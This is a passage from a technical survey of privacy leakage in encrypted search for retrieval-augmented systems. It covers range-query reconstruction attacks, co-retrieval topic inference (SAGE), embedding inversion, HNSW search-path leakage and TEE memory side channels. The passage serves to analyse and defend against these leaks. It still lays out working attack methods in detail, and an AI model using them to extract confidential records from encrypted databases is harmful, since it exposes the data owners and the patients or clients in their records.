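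Recovering the approximate order of the records takes even fewer searches, about ε⁻¹ log(1/ε), under mild conditions on where the records lie. The server can then use outside statistics to estimate values from the order. For example, if it knows the typical distribution of salaries, it can guess that a record about halfway up the order holds roughly the median salary. In Grubbs and colleagues' tests on real data, 50 searches revealed the first two digits of most ZIP codes, and 100 searches revealed most public-sector salaries to within $10,000.

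Lacharité and colleagues obtained similar results when recovering patients' ages from a kind of scheme that leaks more, because the server also learns how many records lie below each bound. After 50 searches, their attack estimated the ages of 55% of one hospital's patients to within five years. These attacks with outside statistics are the most worrying for sparse fields, because they don't need dense data or billions of searches.

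### Result sizes alone

A system that hides which records match a search can still reveal how many match. Kellaris and colleagues also recovered values from result sizes alone, again with about N⁴ log N uniform searches. *Pump up the Volume* (Grubbs, Lacharité and colleagues, 2018) presents a method that ignores how often each size occurs and requires the attacker to observe each possible size only once.

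Suppose a firm settled 3, 5 and 9 cases in three successive years. The six possible ranges return 3, 5, 8, 9, 14 and 17 records. An attacker looks for the sizes of the ranges that begin with the first year, which are 3, 8 and 17. Every other size must be a difference between two of these, and 5 = 8 − 3, 9 = 17 − 8 and 14 = 17 − 3. The first size is the number of cases in the first year, and subtracting each size from the next gives the numbers for the later years. The only other choice that works is 9, 14 and 17, which gives the same yearly numbers in reverse order.

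The counts that the attack recovers can be sensitive, even though it does not reveal which encrypted record belongs to which year. To recover every count, it usually needs dense data and more than about N²/2 records. Over ten years, that is 7,200 records for a field that stores months (N = 120) and about 6.7 million for one that stores days (N ≈ 3,650). Someone must also have made every possible range search, which takes about N² log N searches if they are uniform. On real hospital data, the first stage of the attack alone succeeded for at least 90% of the dense datasets on every attribute except age in days.

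Once a server has the counts, it can estimate the values in newly added records. In a hospital database of about 20,000 records, Grubbs and colleagues could determine a new patient's age to within ten years after a median of 17 searches, and to within two years after 57.

Attackers other than the database server can also estimate how many records a query returns. *Database Reconstruction from Noisy Volumes* (2020) describes a spy program that does this through the processor's cache, by detecting a line of code that the database engine runs once for each record returned. The attack works whether or not the database is encrypted.

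### Nearest values, and searches that are not uniform

Some systems look for the records closest to a given date or amount instead of those within fixed bounds. Kornaropoulos and colleagues published an attack on these one-dimensional nearest-neighbour searches in 2019. Zhang and colleagues explain that each search returns consecutive records in the sorted order, so overlaps between results reveal that order, as they do for range searches.

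Recovering the values is harder. Suppose a user asks for the two records closest to some date, and F, G, H and J have the same years as before. As the date moves forward, the result changes from {F, G} to {G, H} at the midpoint between F and H, and then to {H, J} at the midpoint between G and J. If all dates are equally likely, the server can use the frequency of {G, H} to estimate how far apart those two midpoints are. But many sets of years have the same midpoints. Blackley, Moyer and colleagues credit Kornaropoulos and colleagues with the idea of a reconstruction space, the set of all databases that fit what the server has seen (*How Query Distribution Knowledge Breaks Multidimensional Encrypted Range Queries, With Guarantees*, 2025). When that set is small, any database in it is close to the real one.

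In 2020 Kornaropoulos and colleagues presented an attack on range searches that are not uniform. According to Blackley and colleagues' comparison, it recovers values from sparse data without knowing how people choose their ranges, but it needs the search pattern as well as the access pattern. Repeated searches are useful because the number of different ranges that return the same result depends on the gaps around the returned records. In the example, a range that returns exactly G and H must start in 2018 or 2019 and end in one of the four years from 2020 to 2023, which makes eight ranges. A server that recognises repeated searches can estimate this number even if people search some of the eight ranges far more often than others.

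### Two or more fields at once

A question can restrict the date and the amount together, which makes the range a rectangle, or a higher-dimensional box if there are more fields. Falzon and colleagues' attacks on two fields used either the search pattern or knowledge of how people search. Blackley and colleagues trace the attacks from two fields to any number of fields.

In 2024 Markatou and Tamassia presented an attack that needs only the access pattern, though the data must be dense. It uses the results already seen to deduce the results of searches nobody has made yet. If m is the number of possible combinations of values, it reconstructs an inner part of the database after about m log m uniformly random searches. Some earlier attacks needed to see every possible result, and there can be about m² of them.

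The attack produces a map of which records are neighbours. An attacker must still rotate, stretch and shift this map to recover dates and amounts. Blackley and colleagues object that earlier work aligned the map using the true values, which a real attacker does not have. A competing attack, Remin+, instead plants records with known values. Blackley and colleagues doubt that a server could recognise its planted records once they are encrypted, because all records have the same size.

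Their own attack assumes that the server knows how likely each range is. It counts how often groups of records appear together in results and compares those counts with the frequencies expected for each possible set of values. For two fields, such as date and amount, groups of up to four records are enough, because any range search that returns the earliest, latest, smallest and largest records in a result must also return all the others. With unlimited searches, the attack provably leaves only databases that no other attack could distinguish from the true one.

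The computation needed for that guarantee grows quickly, since 1,000 records already contain about 41 billion groups of four. The guarantee also assumes that the server knows the probability of every range, which favors the attacker. In tests, the attack was more accurate than the earlier ones and improved as the server observed more searches.

### What the theorems assume

The table lists the main results for a single field. Each holds only up to reflection, meaning that the attacker can't distinguish the data from its mirror image, in which the order of values is reversed. The search counts assume that every range is equally likely to be searched, and all except Lacharité and colleagues' bound omit constant factors.

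| Attack | What the server sees | Condition on the data | Searches needed | What it recovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kellaris and colleagues | which records match | none | N⁴ log N | exact values |
| Kellaris and colleagues | which records match | dense | N² log N | exact values |
| Lacharité and colleagues | which records match | dense | N(log N + 3) | exact values |
| *Learning to Reconstruct* | which records match | a record near a quarter point | ε⁻² log(1/ε) | values within ε of the scale, except near the ends |
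| *Learning to Reconstruct* | which records match | mild conditions on spread | ε⁻¹ log(1/ε) | approximate order, except near the ends |
| *Pump up the Volume* | result sizes only | dense, and usually over N²/2 records | N² log N | number of records with each value |

Real searches are not uniform, which affects some attacks more than others. Kellaris and colleagues' attack on sparse data relies on how often records are returned, so it will misplace records if people search mostly for recent dates. Lacharité and colleagues' dense attack and Grubbs and colleagues' order attack do not use frequencies, so uneven searches change only how long they take and how finely they can separate the records.

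If the data are not dense, the server can still recover the order. To recover the values, it also needs search frequencies or outside statistics, and the evidence from ZIP codes and salaries suggests that outside statistics are often enough.

### Filters written by a language model

When a RAG system turns a question into a date filter, it will probably reuse a small number of bounds, such as the start of a year or quarter. Every filter would then return both or neither of two records from the same quarter, so the server could not order them. This protects exact dates but not quarters. Kellaris and colleagues defend their assumption with a related point, arguing that nearly uniform searches over a small part of the scale are realistic.

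For a field that records the month over a ten-year period, N is 120 and Lacharité and colleagues' bound is about 930 searches. If the data were dense and the filters uniform, an office that sends 250 filtered questions a day would reach it in four days. With actual filters, recovery would take longer, perhaps much longer, since few people ask about the period from March 2017 to August 2018. Amounts stored to the nearest dollar are harder to recover exactly, but an attacker could still put them in order and then use a few publicly reported settlements to estimate the others.

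All this assumes that the server sees the full result of the range search. It does when a system first selects every record since 2023, for example, and then runs a vector search among them. *Efficient Privacy-Preserving Range Filtered Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2027; first appeared August 2026) combines the two steps in one encrypted index.

In their scheme, the data owner divides the scale into consecutive intervals with about equal numbers of records, then keeps subdividing them down to single values. The intervals form a tree. The owner builds and uploads a separate HNSW index of the encrypted embeddings for each interval. Authorised users get the tree, but the server does not. The user's software finds a few intervals that together cover exactly the requested range, then sends the labels of their indexes with the encrypted question. The server searches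 those indexes, merges the candidates, ranks the best of them more precisely and returns k identifiers.

The server never receives a date or a bound, but it learns a great deal about how the records relate. Wang and colleagues list what the scheme discloses:

- which records belong to each sub-index, and so which records share a hidden interval
- the topology of each index, meaning its size, layers and links
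- the distances between all the encrypted embeddings
- which sub-indexes each search uses, the path it takes through them, the candidates and the final results.

The server has the first three before anyone asks a question. Because the divisions continue down to single values, it can already tell which records have the same date. When a search arrives, the server can combine the labels with the membership lists to identify every record in the requested range, even though it returns only k of them. It therefore has the input required for the attacks on complete range results.

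Three of the four main datasets in Wang and colleagues' benchmark assign a random whole number from 1 to 10,000 to each of a million records, which makes the data effectively dense. Lacharité and colleagues' bound implies that about 122,000 uniform searches would be enough to recover every number, up to reflection. Wang and colleagues report between 68 and 1,288 searches per second at a recall of 0.95, so a server running at full capacity would process that many in half an hour at most. Wang and colleagues did not test such an attack, and real fields and filters would be less evenly distributed than their random ones.

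Wang and colleagues accept this leakage for speed, and say their scheme is not strictly more secure than the alternatives they tested. Those alternatives check encrypted values one at a time, which takes about 0.03 seconds per check and requires a second server that does not collude with the first. One of them, post-filtering, runs the vector search over the whole corpus and then checks which candidates lie in the range. The main server sees which candidates pass, but does not learn the full set of records in the range.

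### When the server sees only the top results

A design could hide the filtering and reveal only the final k records. Each result would then reveal only some of the records in the range, because a returned record must both satisfy the filter and be close enough in meaning to the question. A missing record may have a date outside the range or may be about something else.

This undermines the reasoning in the four-record example, which relied on records being absent from results. Suppose a user searches the years 2016 to 2021 for the two passages closest to a question about valves. F, G and H all fall in the range, but G concerns an unrelated dispute, so the server returns F and H. An attacker who took {F, H} for a complete range result would conclude that G does not lie between them. No order of the four records is consistent with both that conclusion and the three earlier results. Frequencies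 also become ambiguous, since a record may appear often because of its date or because people keep asking about its subject.

The protection disappears when a range contains k or fewer records, because an exact search then returns all of them. That could happen often with narrow filters or a small corpus. Post-filtering also reveals some of the missing evidence, because each check shows whether the server dropped a candidate as out of range.

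None of the reconstruction attacks described here was designed for filtered top-k results, and the number of searches they need does not carry over to that setting. Zhang and colleagues attacked top-k results to infer the topics of records, not their dates or amounts. These experiments do not show how accurately a server could recover an ordered field from filtered top-k results alone.

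## Vector search: what records retrieved together reveal

Dates and amounts may be hard to recover from top-k results alone, but a server that sees those results can learn a good deal about subject matter, because vector search selects records by subject. Two passages about valve injuries have similar embeddings, so a question that retrieves one will usually retrieve the other. The server can't read either passage, but it sees their identifiers returned together repeatedly.

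The geometry makes this hard to avoid. Suppose the embeddings p and p′ are a distance δ apart. For any question q, the triangle inequality gives

‖q − p′‖ ≤ ‖q − p‖ + δ.

So p′ is at most δ further from the question than p is. A search that returns p leaves out p′ only if the cut-off for the k best records falls between their distances from the question. As two records get closer in meaning, fewer questions can return one without the other.

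Two records are co-retrieved when they appear in the same result. Zhang and colleagues call the information this exposes "semantic neighborhood leakage". To exploit it, a server only has to recognise identifiers from one search to the next. It does not need similarity scores, the order of the results or repeated questions. Giving every record a new but permanent identifier would not reduce the leakage.

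### Seven records and five searches

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the leak with seven encrypted medical records, numbered 1 to 7, and five searches, a to e, that return three records each. The server sees a = {1, 2, 3}, b = {1, 2, 4}, c = {2, 3, 4}, d = {5, 6, 7} and e = {4, 5, 6}.

A plain count of shared results would mislead, since a record that turns up everywhere shares some results with almost every other record. The researchers therefore use a ratio. If S(i) is the set of searches that returned record i, the overlap weight of records i and j is

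w(i, j) = |S(i) ∩ S(j)| / |S(i) ∪ S(j)|,

the number of searches that returned both, divided by the number that returned at least one. Three searches returned record 1 or record 2, and two of them returned both, so the weight is 2/3. Records 5 and 6 always appear together, so their weight is 1. Records 4 and 5 have only search e in common, out of four that returned either, which gives 1/4. The same calculation for every pair produces this table.

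| | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **2** | | 2/3 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **3** | | | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **4** | | | | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| **5** | | | | | 1 | 1/2 |
| **6** | | | | | | 1/2 |

The records fall into two groups, {1, 2, 3, 4} and {5, 6, 7}. The only links between the groups run through record 4. Its weights with records 1, 2 and 3 add up to 1, and its weights with 5, 6 and 7 add up to 1/2, so it fits better with the first group.

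Suppose the larger group is mostly cardiology records and the smaller one mostly dermatology. The server cannot learn from the table which group is which, or even that the records are medical.

### From groups to names

Zhang and colleagues' attack, SAGE, uses one of two kinds of auxiliary knowledge to name the groups. Both versions assume that the server has the list of possible categories and that each record belongs to exactly one.

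One version of the attack requires only rough estimates of how common each category is. It divides the records into as many groups as there are categories, then matches groups to categories by comparing their sizes with the expected proportions. If cardiology is the more common specialty, the group of four probably contains the cardiology records. The attack then moves individual records between groups to bring the group sizes closer to the expected proportions. The researchers suggest that national statistics on diagnoses could provide these estimates for a hospital database.

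In the other version, the server must know the true categories of a few records and which encrypted identifiers belong to them. If record 2 is a known cardiology case and record 6 is a known dermatology case, each is evidence about the categories of the records it overlaps with and of the rest of its group. SAGE combines these two kinds of evidence.

Either version then infers the topic of each question by majority vote. Search e returned records 4, 5 and 6. If the server has labelled record 4 as cardiology and the other two as dermatology, it concludes that the question was about dermatology.

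Naming groups by size works only if the sizes are different enough. Zhang and colleagues prove that the matching is correct if the groups correspond one-to-one to categories and

Δ > 2(ε₁ + ε₂),

where Δ is the smallest difference between the true shares of any two categories, ε₁ is the largest error in the group sizes and ε₂ is the largest error in the server's estimates. The matching can also succeed when the condition fails, but then nothing guarantees it.

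### Results on four datasets

The researchers tested SAGE on four public datasets: 52,010 news articles from AG News (4 categories), 28,781 items from Yahoo Answers (10 categories), 100,000 medical exam questions from MedMCQA (21 categories), and 6,982 photographs from CIFAR-100 (100 categories). In each run the server saw 2,000 searches, each returning exactly the 100 nearest records. The queries came from the same datasets but were not among the stored records. For the version that uses proportions, they estimated the proportions from a simulated sample of 1,000 labels. For the version that uses known labels, they disclosed the categories of a random 1% of the stored records.

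Before running the attack, they checked whether the overlaps were related to the categories. On average, the weight between two records of the same category was 6 to 25 times the weight between records of different categories, depending on the dataset. They also shuffled the labels 500 times in each of ten runs, and no shuffle produced a ratio as high as the real one.

The table gives the average accuracy over the ten runs, in percent. The figures for records include only those that at least one search returned (between 78% and 98% of each collection) and exclude disclosed records.

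| Dataset | Records: always guessing the commonest category | Records: proportions only | Records: 1% of labels known | Questions: proportions only | Questions: 1% of labels known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 45.1 | 66.9 | 84.3 | 68.1 | 87.4 |
| Yahoo Answers | 31.8 | 36.1 | 64.9 | 20.5 | 63.6 |
| MedMCQA | 9.6 | 7.3 | 47.0 | 7.5 | 52.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 5.3 | 1.9 | 27.8 | 0.8 | 20.3 |

With 1% of labels known, the attack did far better than guessing on every dataset, even with surprisingly little evidence. In MedMCQA, records that appeared at least once were in only 2.6 of the 2,000 results on average. A simpler method, which gives each record the label of the known record it overlapped with most, was right for 79.8% of AG News records and 40.1% of MedMCQA records. Most of the accuracy therefore comes from the leak itself, so an owner should not rely on an attacker lacking SAGE's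 refinements.

Accuracy on CIFAR-100 was low partly because the server had so few labels. It had labels for 1% of the 6,982 records, or about 70, so at least 30 of the 100 categories had no known example. When the researchers disclosed 5% of the labels, accuracy rose from 27.8% to 43.0%. On AG News, 0.1% of the labels, or about 52 articles, was enough for 81.6% accuracy.

With proportions only, the attack did well on AG News, slightly better than guessing on Yahoo Answers, and worse than guessing on the other two datasets. Even the AG News result was unreliable, with a standard deviation of 18 percentage points between runs, compared with 0.6 points when labels were known.

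The condition on Δ helps explain the failures. The researchers sampled AG News and CIFAR-100 unevenly. The four AG News categories made up about 48%, 24%, 16% and 12% of the collection, so the smallest gap is 4 percentage points, and the server can tolerate a combined error of 2 points. CIFAR-100 has 100 categories, and the 50th and 51st largest differ by less than 0.01 points. A sample of 1,000 labels typically misjudges the share of a category of that size by about 0.3 points, so the server has no real chance of telling the two apart.

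On these datasets, this version grouped records much better than it named the groups. With the best possible names for its groups, 31.6% of MedMCQA records and 33.8% of CIFAR-100 records would have had the right label. Zhang and colleagues needed the true labels to calculate this, so a server could not do the same, but the low scores on these two datasets clearly understate how much information the log held.

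The success on AG News also depended on the uneven sampling. If the four categories were equally large, an attacker could not use the sizes of the groups to name them. A law firm that does roughly equal amounts of employment, property and tax work would be fairly safe from this version of the attack, but not from the version that uses known labels.

### Fewer searches and shorter results

An office that asks 250 questions a day would produce 2,000 searches in eight working days. Even a much shorter log is useful to the server. Zhang and colleagues varied the number of searches from 100 to 4,000 and measured these accuracies with known labels.

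| Dataset | 100 searches | 4,000 searches |
|---|---|---|
| AG News | 80.0% | 85.3% |
| Yahoo Answers | 51.2% | 66.4% |
| MedMCQA | 32.8% | 49.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 17.8% | 28.3% |

The figures for 100 searches include only records that the server had seen, so they make the leak look worse than it is. A hundred searches with 100 results each can return at most 10,000 different records, which is less than a fifth of the AG News collection and a tenth of MedMCQA. A short log exposes fewer records, and on every dataset except AG News it also exposes them much less accurately. When the server had only proportions, more searches helped it on AG News and Yahoo Answers but made no consistent difference on the other two datasets.

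The number of results matters more for RAG, since many systems give the model only a handful of passages. A result with 100 records contains 4,950 pairs, while a result with five contains ten. The researchers varied the number of results, k, from 5 to 200. With known labels, accuracy improved at first as k grew, then levelled off or fell on some datasets, probably because longer results include records from neighbouring categories. When only the proportions were known, accuracy rose and fell without a clear pattern. A system that retrieves five passages at a time is therefore likely to leak less than the main experiments suggest, at least for the same number of searches. It also reveals fewer records, since 2,000 searches return at most 10,000.

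That comfort applies only if the server sees just five records, and many private designs fetch more and narrow them down later. Ye and colleagues add random noise to each question before encrypting it, so the server must return extra records to be sure of including the right ones. In a corpus of 100,000 passages, guaranteeing the true top five took between 58 and 982 records, depending on the amount of noise and the length of the embeddings. The user decrypts them all and keeps five. The noise makes the overlaps less precise, but each result contains many more of them, and it is unclear which effect is stronger. An owner judging the leak should count the records that leave the server, because far fewer may reach the prompt.

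### Encryption that keeps distances comparable

The main experiments ran exact searches on unencrypted embeddings, and the attack used only the identifiers. Real encrypted search can be less accurate, and its errors might hide the groups. Zhang and colleagues tested this with distance-comparison-preserving encryption, the method described earlier that lets a server rank encrypted embeddings by distance.

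Fuchsbauer, Ghosal and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Distance-Comparison-Preserving Symmetric Encryption*, introduced the method for nearest-neighbour search. They chose to preserve comparisons only approximately. This improves security, and large vector searches are usually approximate anyway. Their scheme, called Scale-and-Perturb, encrypts an embedding x as

x′ = s·x + λ,

where s is a secret scaling factor and λ is a random shift of length at most sβ/4. The owner chooses β, which controls how much noise the encryption adds.

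The guarantee holds because encryption shifts each scaled embedding by at most sβ/4, which changes the scaled distance between two embeddings by at most sβ/2. If one passage is closer to the question than another by more than β, the difference after scaling is more than sβ. At worst, the shifts increase the shorter distance by sβ/2 and reduce the longer one by sβ/2, a total change of sβ, which is too small to reverse the order.

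IronCore Labs already sells this kind of encryption in its Cloaked AI product. According to the company's *How It Works*, the product scales and perturbs each vector, then rearranges its entries in a secret order. Every vector from the same customer gets the same rearrangement, so this step doesn't change the distances between them. According to the same documentation, a larger setting makes the original vector harder to guess but the search less accurate.

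Fuchsbauer and colleagues prove that their scheme prevents one form of membership inference, in which an attacker tries to learn whether a particular item is in the data. If the embeddings follow a normal distribution, the scheme also resists attempts to estimate how frequent particular values are. These guarantees apply to the encrypted vectors. The scheme does not hide which records a search returns, because its purpose is to return the nearest ones. *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality* describes the general difficulty that a server can search encrypted data only if the encryption preserves some of the structure that confidentiality would require it to remove.

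The encryption preserves the structure that a server could use to group records by topic. Ye and colleagues tried to preserve less of it with a variant that adds more noise to the stored embeddings (up to 3sβ/8) and less to the question (up to sβ/8). The combined noise between a question and a stored embedding is at most sβ/2, so the ranking guarantee for questions still holds. Between two stored embeddings, the combined noise can reach 3sβ/4, which is too much for the guarantee to cover. The server therefore has less reliable information about which files are similar before anyone searches. Once searches begin, it can gradually recover that information by observing which files are retrieved together.

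Zhang and colleagues ran the test on Quiver, the open-source database whose responses they had inspected for stable identifiers. The client encrypted the stored embeddings and the questions, Quiver searched them using an HNSW index, and the researchers recorded the identifiers it returned. They tried four noise levels. At the highest, β = 1.6, encryption shifts an embedding of length 1 by up to 0.4. The table compares this setting with exact search, in percent.

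| Dataset | Recall in Quiver | Known labels: exact search | Known labels: Quiver | Proportions only: exact search | Proportions only: Quiver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 76.9 | 84.3 | 84.2 | 66.9 | 61.7 |
| Yahoo Answers | 74.8 | 64.9 | 64.7 | 36.1 | 32.8 |
| MedMCQA | 76.9 | 47.0 | 46.9 | 7.3 | 5.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 68.8 | 27.8 | 27.1 | 1.9 | 1.9 |

Encrypted search missed roughly a quarter to a third of the true nearest records, but the attack with known labels lost less than one percentage point of accuracy. The attack with only proportions lost about five points on AG News, which is small compared with the variation between runs.

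This is probably because every substitution lowers recall, but only substitutions from another category affect a topic attack. Even the smallest AG News category has around 6,000 articles. If the noise pushes the 90th nearest article out of the result, its replacement is probably on the same subject, so the user gets a slightly worse answer while the server can infer the topic as well as before.

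A false neighbour can reveal just as much about the topic as a true one, which weakens a common argument for adding noise. In *Privacy-Preserving Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search on High-Dimensional Data*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use the same encryption to pick out candidates, and set β so that recall at this stage is about 50%. They reason that an attacker then has only an even chance of guessing a true neighbour. The server then compares the candidates exactly, using a different kind of encryption, and returns the corrected top k, so it sees an accurate result however noisy the candidates were. Liu and colleagues openly accept that their index reveals which vectors are neighbours, in return for speed.

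SAGE used only the final identifiers. It ignored the path of each search through the index, which can leak more.

### Why encryption stops text recovery but not grouping

Encrypting embeddings is still worthwhile, because unencrypted ones can expose the text itself. In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) trained a model to reconstruct a text from its embedding by repeatedly embedding its current guess, comparing the result with the target embedding and correcting the guess. It recovered 92% of 32-token passages exactly (a token is a word or part of one). It also recovered 89% of the invented full names that other researchers had inserted into clinical notes.

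Longer texts are harder to recover from their embeddings. With an OpenAI embedding model, Morris and colleagues exactly recovered 60.9% of texts of up to 32 tokens, but only 8.0% of texts that averaged 81 tokens. Text can still be recovered from the embeddings of newer models. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) applied the same method to a more recent OpenAI model and recovered 47.4% of health-related prompts, ignoring differences in capitalization and surrounding spaces. The prompts were 60 to 80 characters long, often used standard phrasing, and were not medical records.

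Results on real documents vary widely. In *Ghost Vectors*, Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026) tried to recover text from embeddings that vector databases had marked as deleted but left on disk. They recovered 25.5% of personal names and 46.4% of locations from embeddings of short biographies, but almost nothing from those of real intensive-care notes.

All of these attacks require an embedding that the attacker can read. The reconstruction attacks compared in *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) also require either access to the embedding model or leaked pairs of texts and embeddings. SAGE requires none of these, but it recovers only a category, whereas the other attacks recover sentences.

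Noise also affects the two kinds of attack very differently. Ye and colleagues measured text recovery with BLEU, a score out of 100 for how closely two texts match in wording. Their encryption reduced the score from 83.0 to 12.4 while shifting an embedding of length 1 by at most 0.075. The shift in the Quiver test was up to five times as large, yet it barely affected the attack with known labels. Grouping tolerates more noise because an embedding only has to stay in the right neighbourhood, whereas rebuilding a sentence requires its nearly exact position. An attack designed for encrypted embeddings might recover more text than the low BLEU score suggests. But even if encryption prevented text recovery completely, the server could still use co-retrieval.

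### How much a topic gives away

How serious a breach is depends on which category is recovered. Identifying one of the four AG News categories reveals at most two bits of information, and learning that a law firm's record concerns "business" reveals almost nothing. Learning a diagnosis is more serious, as is learning the topic of a question if the server also knows who asked it or when. If a firm that rarely handles insolvency begins to ask about it several times a day, that change would interest a competitor or journalist even without access to the files.

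The server's guesses are correct 47.0% of the time on MedMCQA and 84.3% of the time on AG News. The errors limit what it can conclude about any one record. Such guesses would be poor evidence about a particular patient, but they might give a reasonable idea of what a corpus contains and which subjects people are asking about.

The experiments were also simpler than a real deployment. Each item had one label from a fixed list that the server had, while a settlement file may concern product liability, insurance and personal injury at once. The collection did not change during a run. The questions were a random sample from the same dataset as the records, whereas office workers tend to ask repeatedly about a few current matters. Such repetition would give the server strong evidence about some records and none about many others.

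Known labels may also be hard to obtain. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an encrypted database of scientific papers that keeps the papers' public identifiers, which would let anyone look up their subjects. Random identifiers, like those Quiver returns, would prevent this lookup. The server's operator might then know that a firm holds certain public court filings but be unable to tell which encrypted records they are. Using docket numbers as record identifiers would remove this protection.

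A RAG corpus also differs in usually storing short passages. Several passages from one contract or one patient's notes may lie close together, so a group might correspond to a client or a case. Such groups could reveal more than a topic would, or they could break up the topics and make them harder to name. Zhang and colleagues tested neither possibility, and theirs is the only study discussed here that measures this leak directly.

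A provider that keeps its logs can also spend years collecting groups of records that are retrieved together, without knowing what any group means. If someone later leaks a few dozen labelled records with identifiers that match the log, the provider can use the groups to label the old records and questions as well.

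## Index and memory accesses: what the search reveals on its way to a result

Zhang and colleagues inferred topics by combining the list of records that each search returned with auxiliary knowledge. A designer could hide that list, for example by letting the client pick the final records from encrypted scores. But the server may still see which records the search reads before it produces a result. Unless the search reads the entire corpus, those records depend on the question.

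Leakage from index and memory accesses matters most when the encryption is strong. Under distance-comparison-preserving encryption, the server can already work out roughly which stored embeddings are close together. Homomorphic encryption hides those distances, but a fast search still has to move towards the records nearest the query, and the entries it accesses on the way reveal some of the hidden information.

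### One search through the graph

Suppose the system searches a three-layer HNSW index to answer the partner's question about Halden valves. The server can't read the embeddings, but it can detect which ones the search accesses.

| Stage | Records read | Where the search goes next |
|---|---|---|
| Top layer | 40 (the fixed entry point), then its neighbours 12 and 77 | 77 |
| Middle layer | 77's neighbours 31 and 58 | 58 |
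| Bottom layer | 58's neighbours 19, 63 and 64, then 63's neighbours 65 and 66 | no closer record, so it stops |
| Documents | passages 63, 64 and 66 | the prompt |

The entry point reveals nothing, because every search starts there. The first move does reveal something. The search read records 12 and 77 and continued from 77, so the question q must be closer to 77:

cos(q, x₇₇) > cos(q, x₁₂),

where x₇₇ and x₁₂ are the two embeddings. Every later move adds another comparison. If the provider owns the corpus, as with a commercial database of judgments, it can read both embeddings, and each comparison narrows down what the question could have been. A server that can't read them can still compare paths. Two searches that both end around record 63 are probably about much the same matter.

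By the bottom layer, the search is already close to the answer. Even if the client chose the final three records in secret, the server would know that they were probably among the six records that the search had read in that layer or started from. If the system then requests the passages by their identifiers, as in the last row of the table, the server learns exactly which three were chosen.

The path also covers more of the corpus than the result does. This search returned three records but read ten.

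The server can still see the search path when the client makes the decisions. In one version of Li and colleagues' design, the server computes encrypted distances, and the client decrypts them and tells the server which record to continue from. The server therefore sees every choice the client makes, without seeing the distances. Li and colleagues' security proof allows the server to learn the local orderings that these choices reveal.

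### How much of an index the paths reveal

A server that doesn't already have the edges of an HNSW index, which are the links between records, can try to infer them from the search paths. Li and colleagues simulated this on 100,000 samples from TriviaQA, a public question-answering dataset. Their attacker observed 10,000 searches, which an office that asks 250 questions a day would produce in 40 working days. Without the researchers' proposed protections of decoys and index rebuilding, the attacker recovered 34.7% of the edges, with a false-positive rate of 8.2%.

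That is more than their own security proof implies. The proof assumes that an attacker can detect an edge only if a search visits its two records consecutively, and that a random search crosses any particular edge with a probability of at most 1 in 100,000. Under these assumptions, the attacker should have seen at most about a tenth of the edges after 10,000 searches. The measured figure is the safer guide, because either the simulated searches crossed edges more often than the proof assumes or the attacker correctly inferred edges it never saw.

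It is also unclear why the server in this design would need to infer the edges, since it builds the graph itself and looks up each record's neighbours during a search. Under the leakage profile, it can also learn which records share a cluster before anyone submits a query. In Wang and colleagues' range-filtered scheme, the profile includes every edge. The 34.7% figure is therefore most informative about designs in which the server sees which records a search reads but cannot read the links directly.

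In the bottom layer, an edge usually means that two records are close in meaning. It might join two passages from the same settlement, or accounts of similar injuries in different cases. The upper layers hold so few records that even near neighbours may have little in common. An edge does not reveal either record's topic or words, or how far apart the two are. Much as with co-retrieval, an operator who finds out what one record concerns can use the edges to guess which others concern the same thing. Li and colleagues measured how many edges their attacker recovered, but not how well it could then infer topics.

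Indexes without a graph leak in a similar way. Isozaki, Bratina and Kim (2026), in *Billion-Scale Nearest-Neighbor Search under Fully Homomorphic Encryption on a Single GPU*, describe a search over 1.39 billion image embeddings. They divide the embeddings into a million small clusters and group those into about 1,000 large ones. A search then works as follows:

1. The client encrypts its query and sends it to the server, which computes encrypted scores for all the large clusters.
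2. The client decrypts the scores, chooses the best 16 large clusters and requests the small clusters inside them, about 18,000 in all.
3. The server scores those, and the client chooses the best 64.
4. The server scores every embedding in the 64 small clusters, and the client decrypts the scores and keeps the top ten.

The server sees the requests in steps 2 and 3, but never the query, a score or the answer. The 64 small clusters alone narrow the answer to roughly 90,000 of the 1.39 billion embeddings.

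Isozaki and colleagues then calculated what a server could learn from 10,000 searches by tracking which clusters clients requested together. The server could work out almost perfectly which of the most-used small clusters belonged to the same large one. On average, it could also identify 72% of a large cluster's ten nearest neighbours and 22% of a small cluster's. The 22% figure comes from a sample of about 4,000 well-connected clusters, so it overstates what the server could learn about rarely used ones. But 10,000 searches involve only 640,000 selections from a million small clusters, and the server could probably learn more from a longer log.

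The requests also show which questions are related. Random pairs of queries had an average cosine similarity of 0.44, while pairs that requested the same small cluster averaged 0.68. On a second collection, of a billion image descriptors, pairs that shared a small cluster were 8.4 times as similar as random pairs. Such overlaps are rare, at about one pair in a thousand on the first collection, but they are strong evidence that two queries are related.

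Isozaki and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound because they assume that the server can tell which requests belong to the same search. That could be difficult on a busy service handling many clients' requests at once, but it would probably be easy on one that serves a law firm with a few dozen users.

### Why the operator can see memory pages

Running the search inside a TEE keeps the index, the question and the path in protected memory, but the TEE still relies on the operator's software to manage that memory. Computers handle memory in blocks called pages, typically of 4 KB. The operating system, or on a rented machine the hypervisor (the software that runs the virtual machines), decides where to put each page and when to move it. Encryption hides what a page contains, but it may not hide that a program has just used the page.

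How much the operator can see depends on the hardware. With Intel's older SGX technology, the processor marks each page that a program uses, and the operating system can read the marks. AMD's SEV-SNP protects whole virtual machines, but the hypervisor still controls the tables that map a protected machine's memory to physical memory (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, *AMD SEV-SNP*, 2026). The design explicitly does not protect against side channels, which are leaks through a program's observable behaviour. A cloud operator has full control of the host, which is enough to force SEV-SNP to reveal each page request, according to *Hardening Confidential Federated Compute against Side-channel Attacks* (2026).

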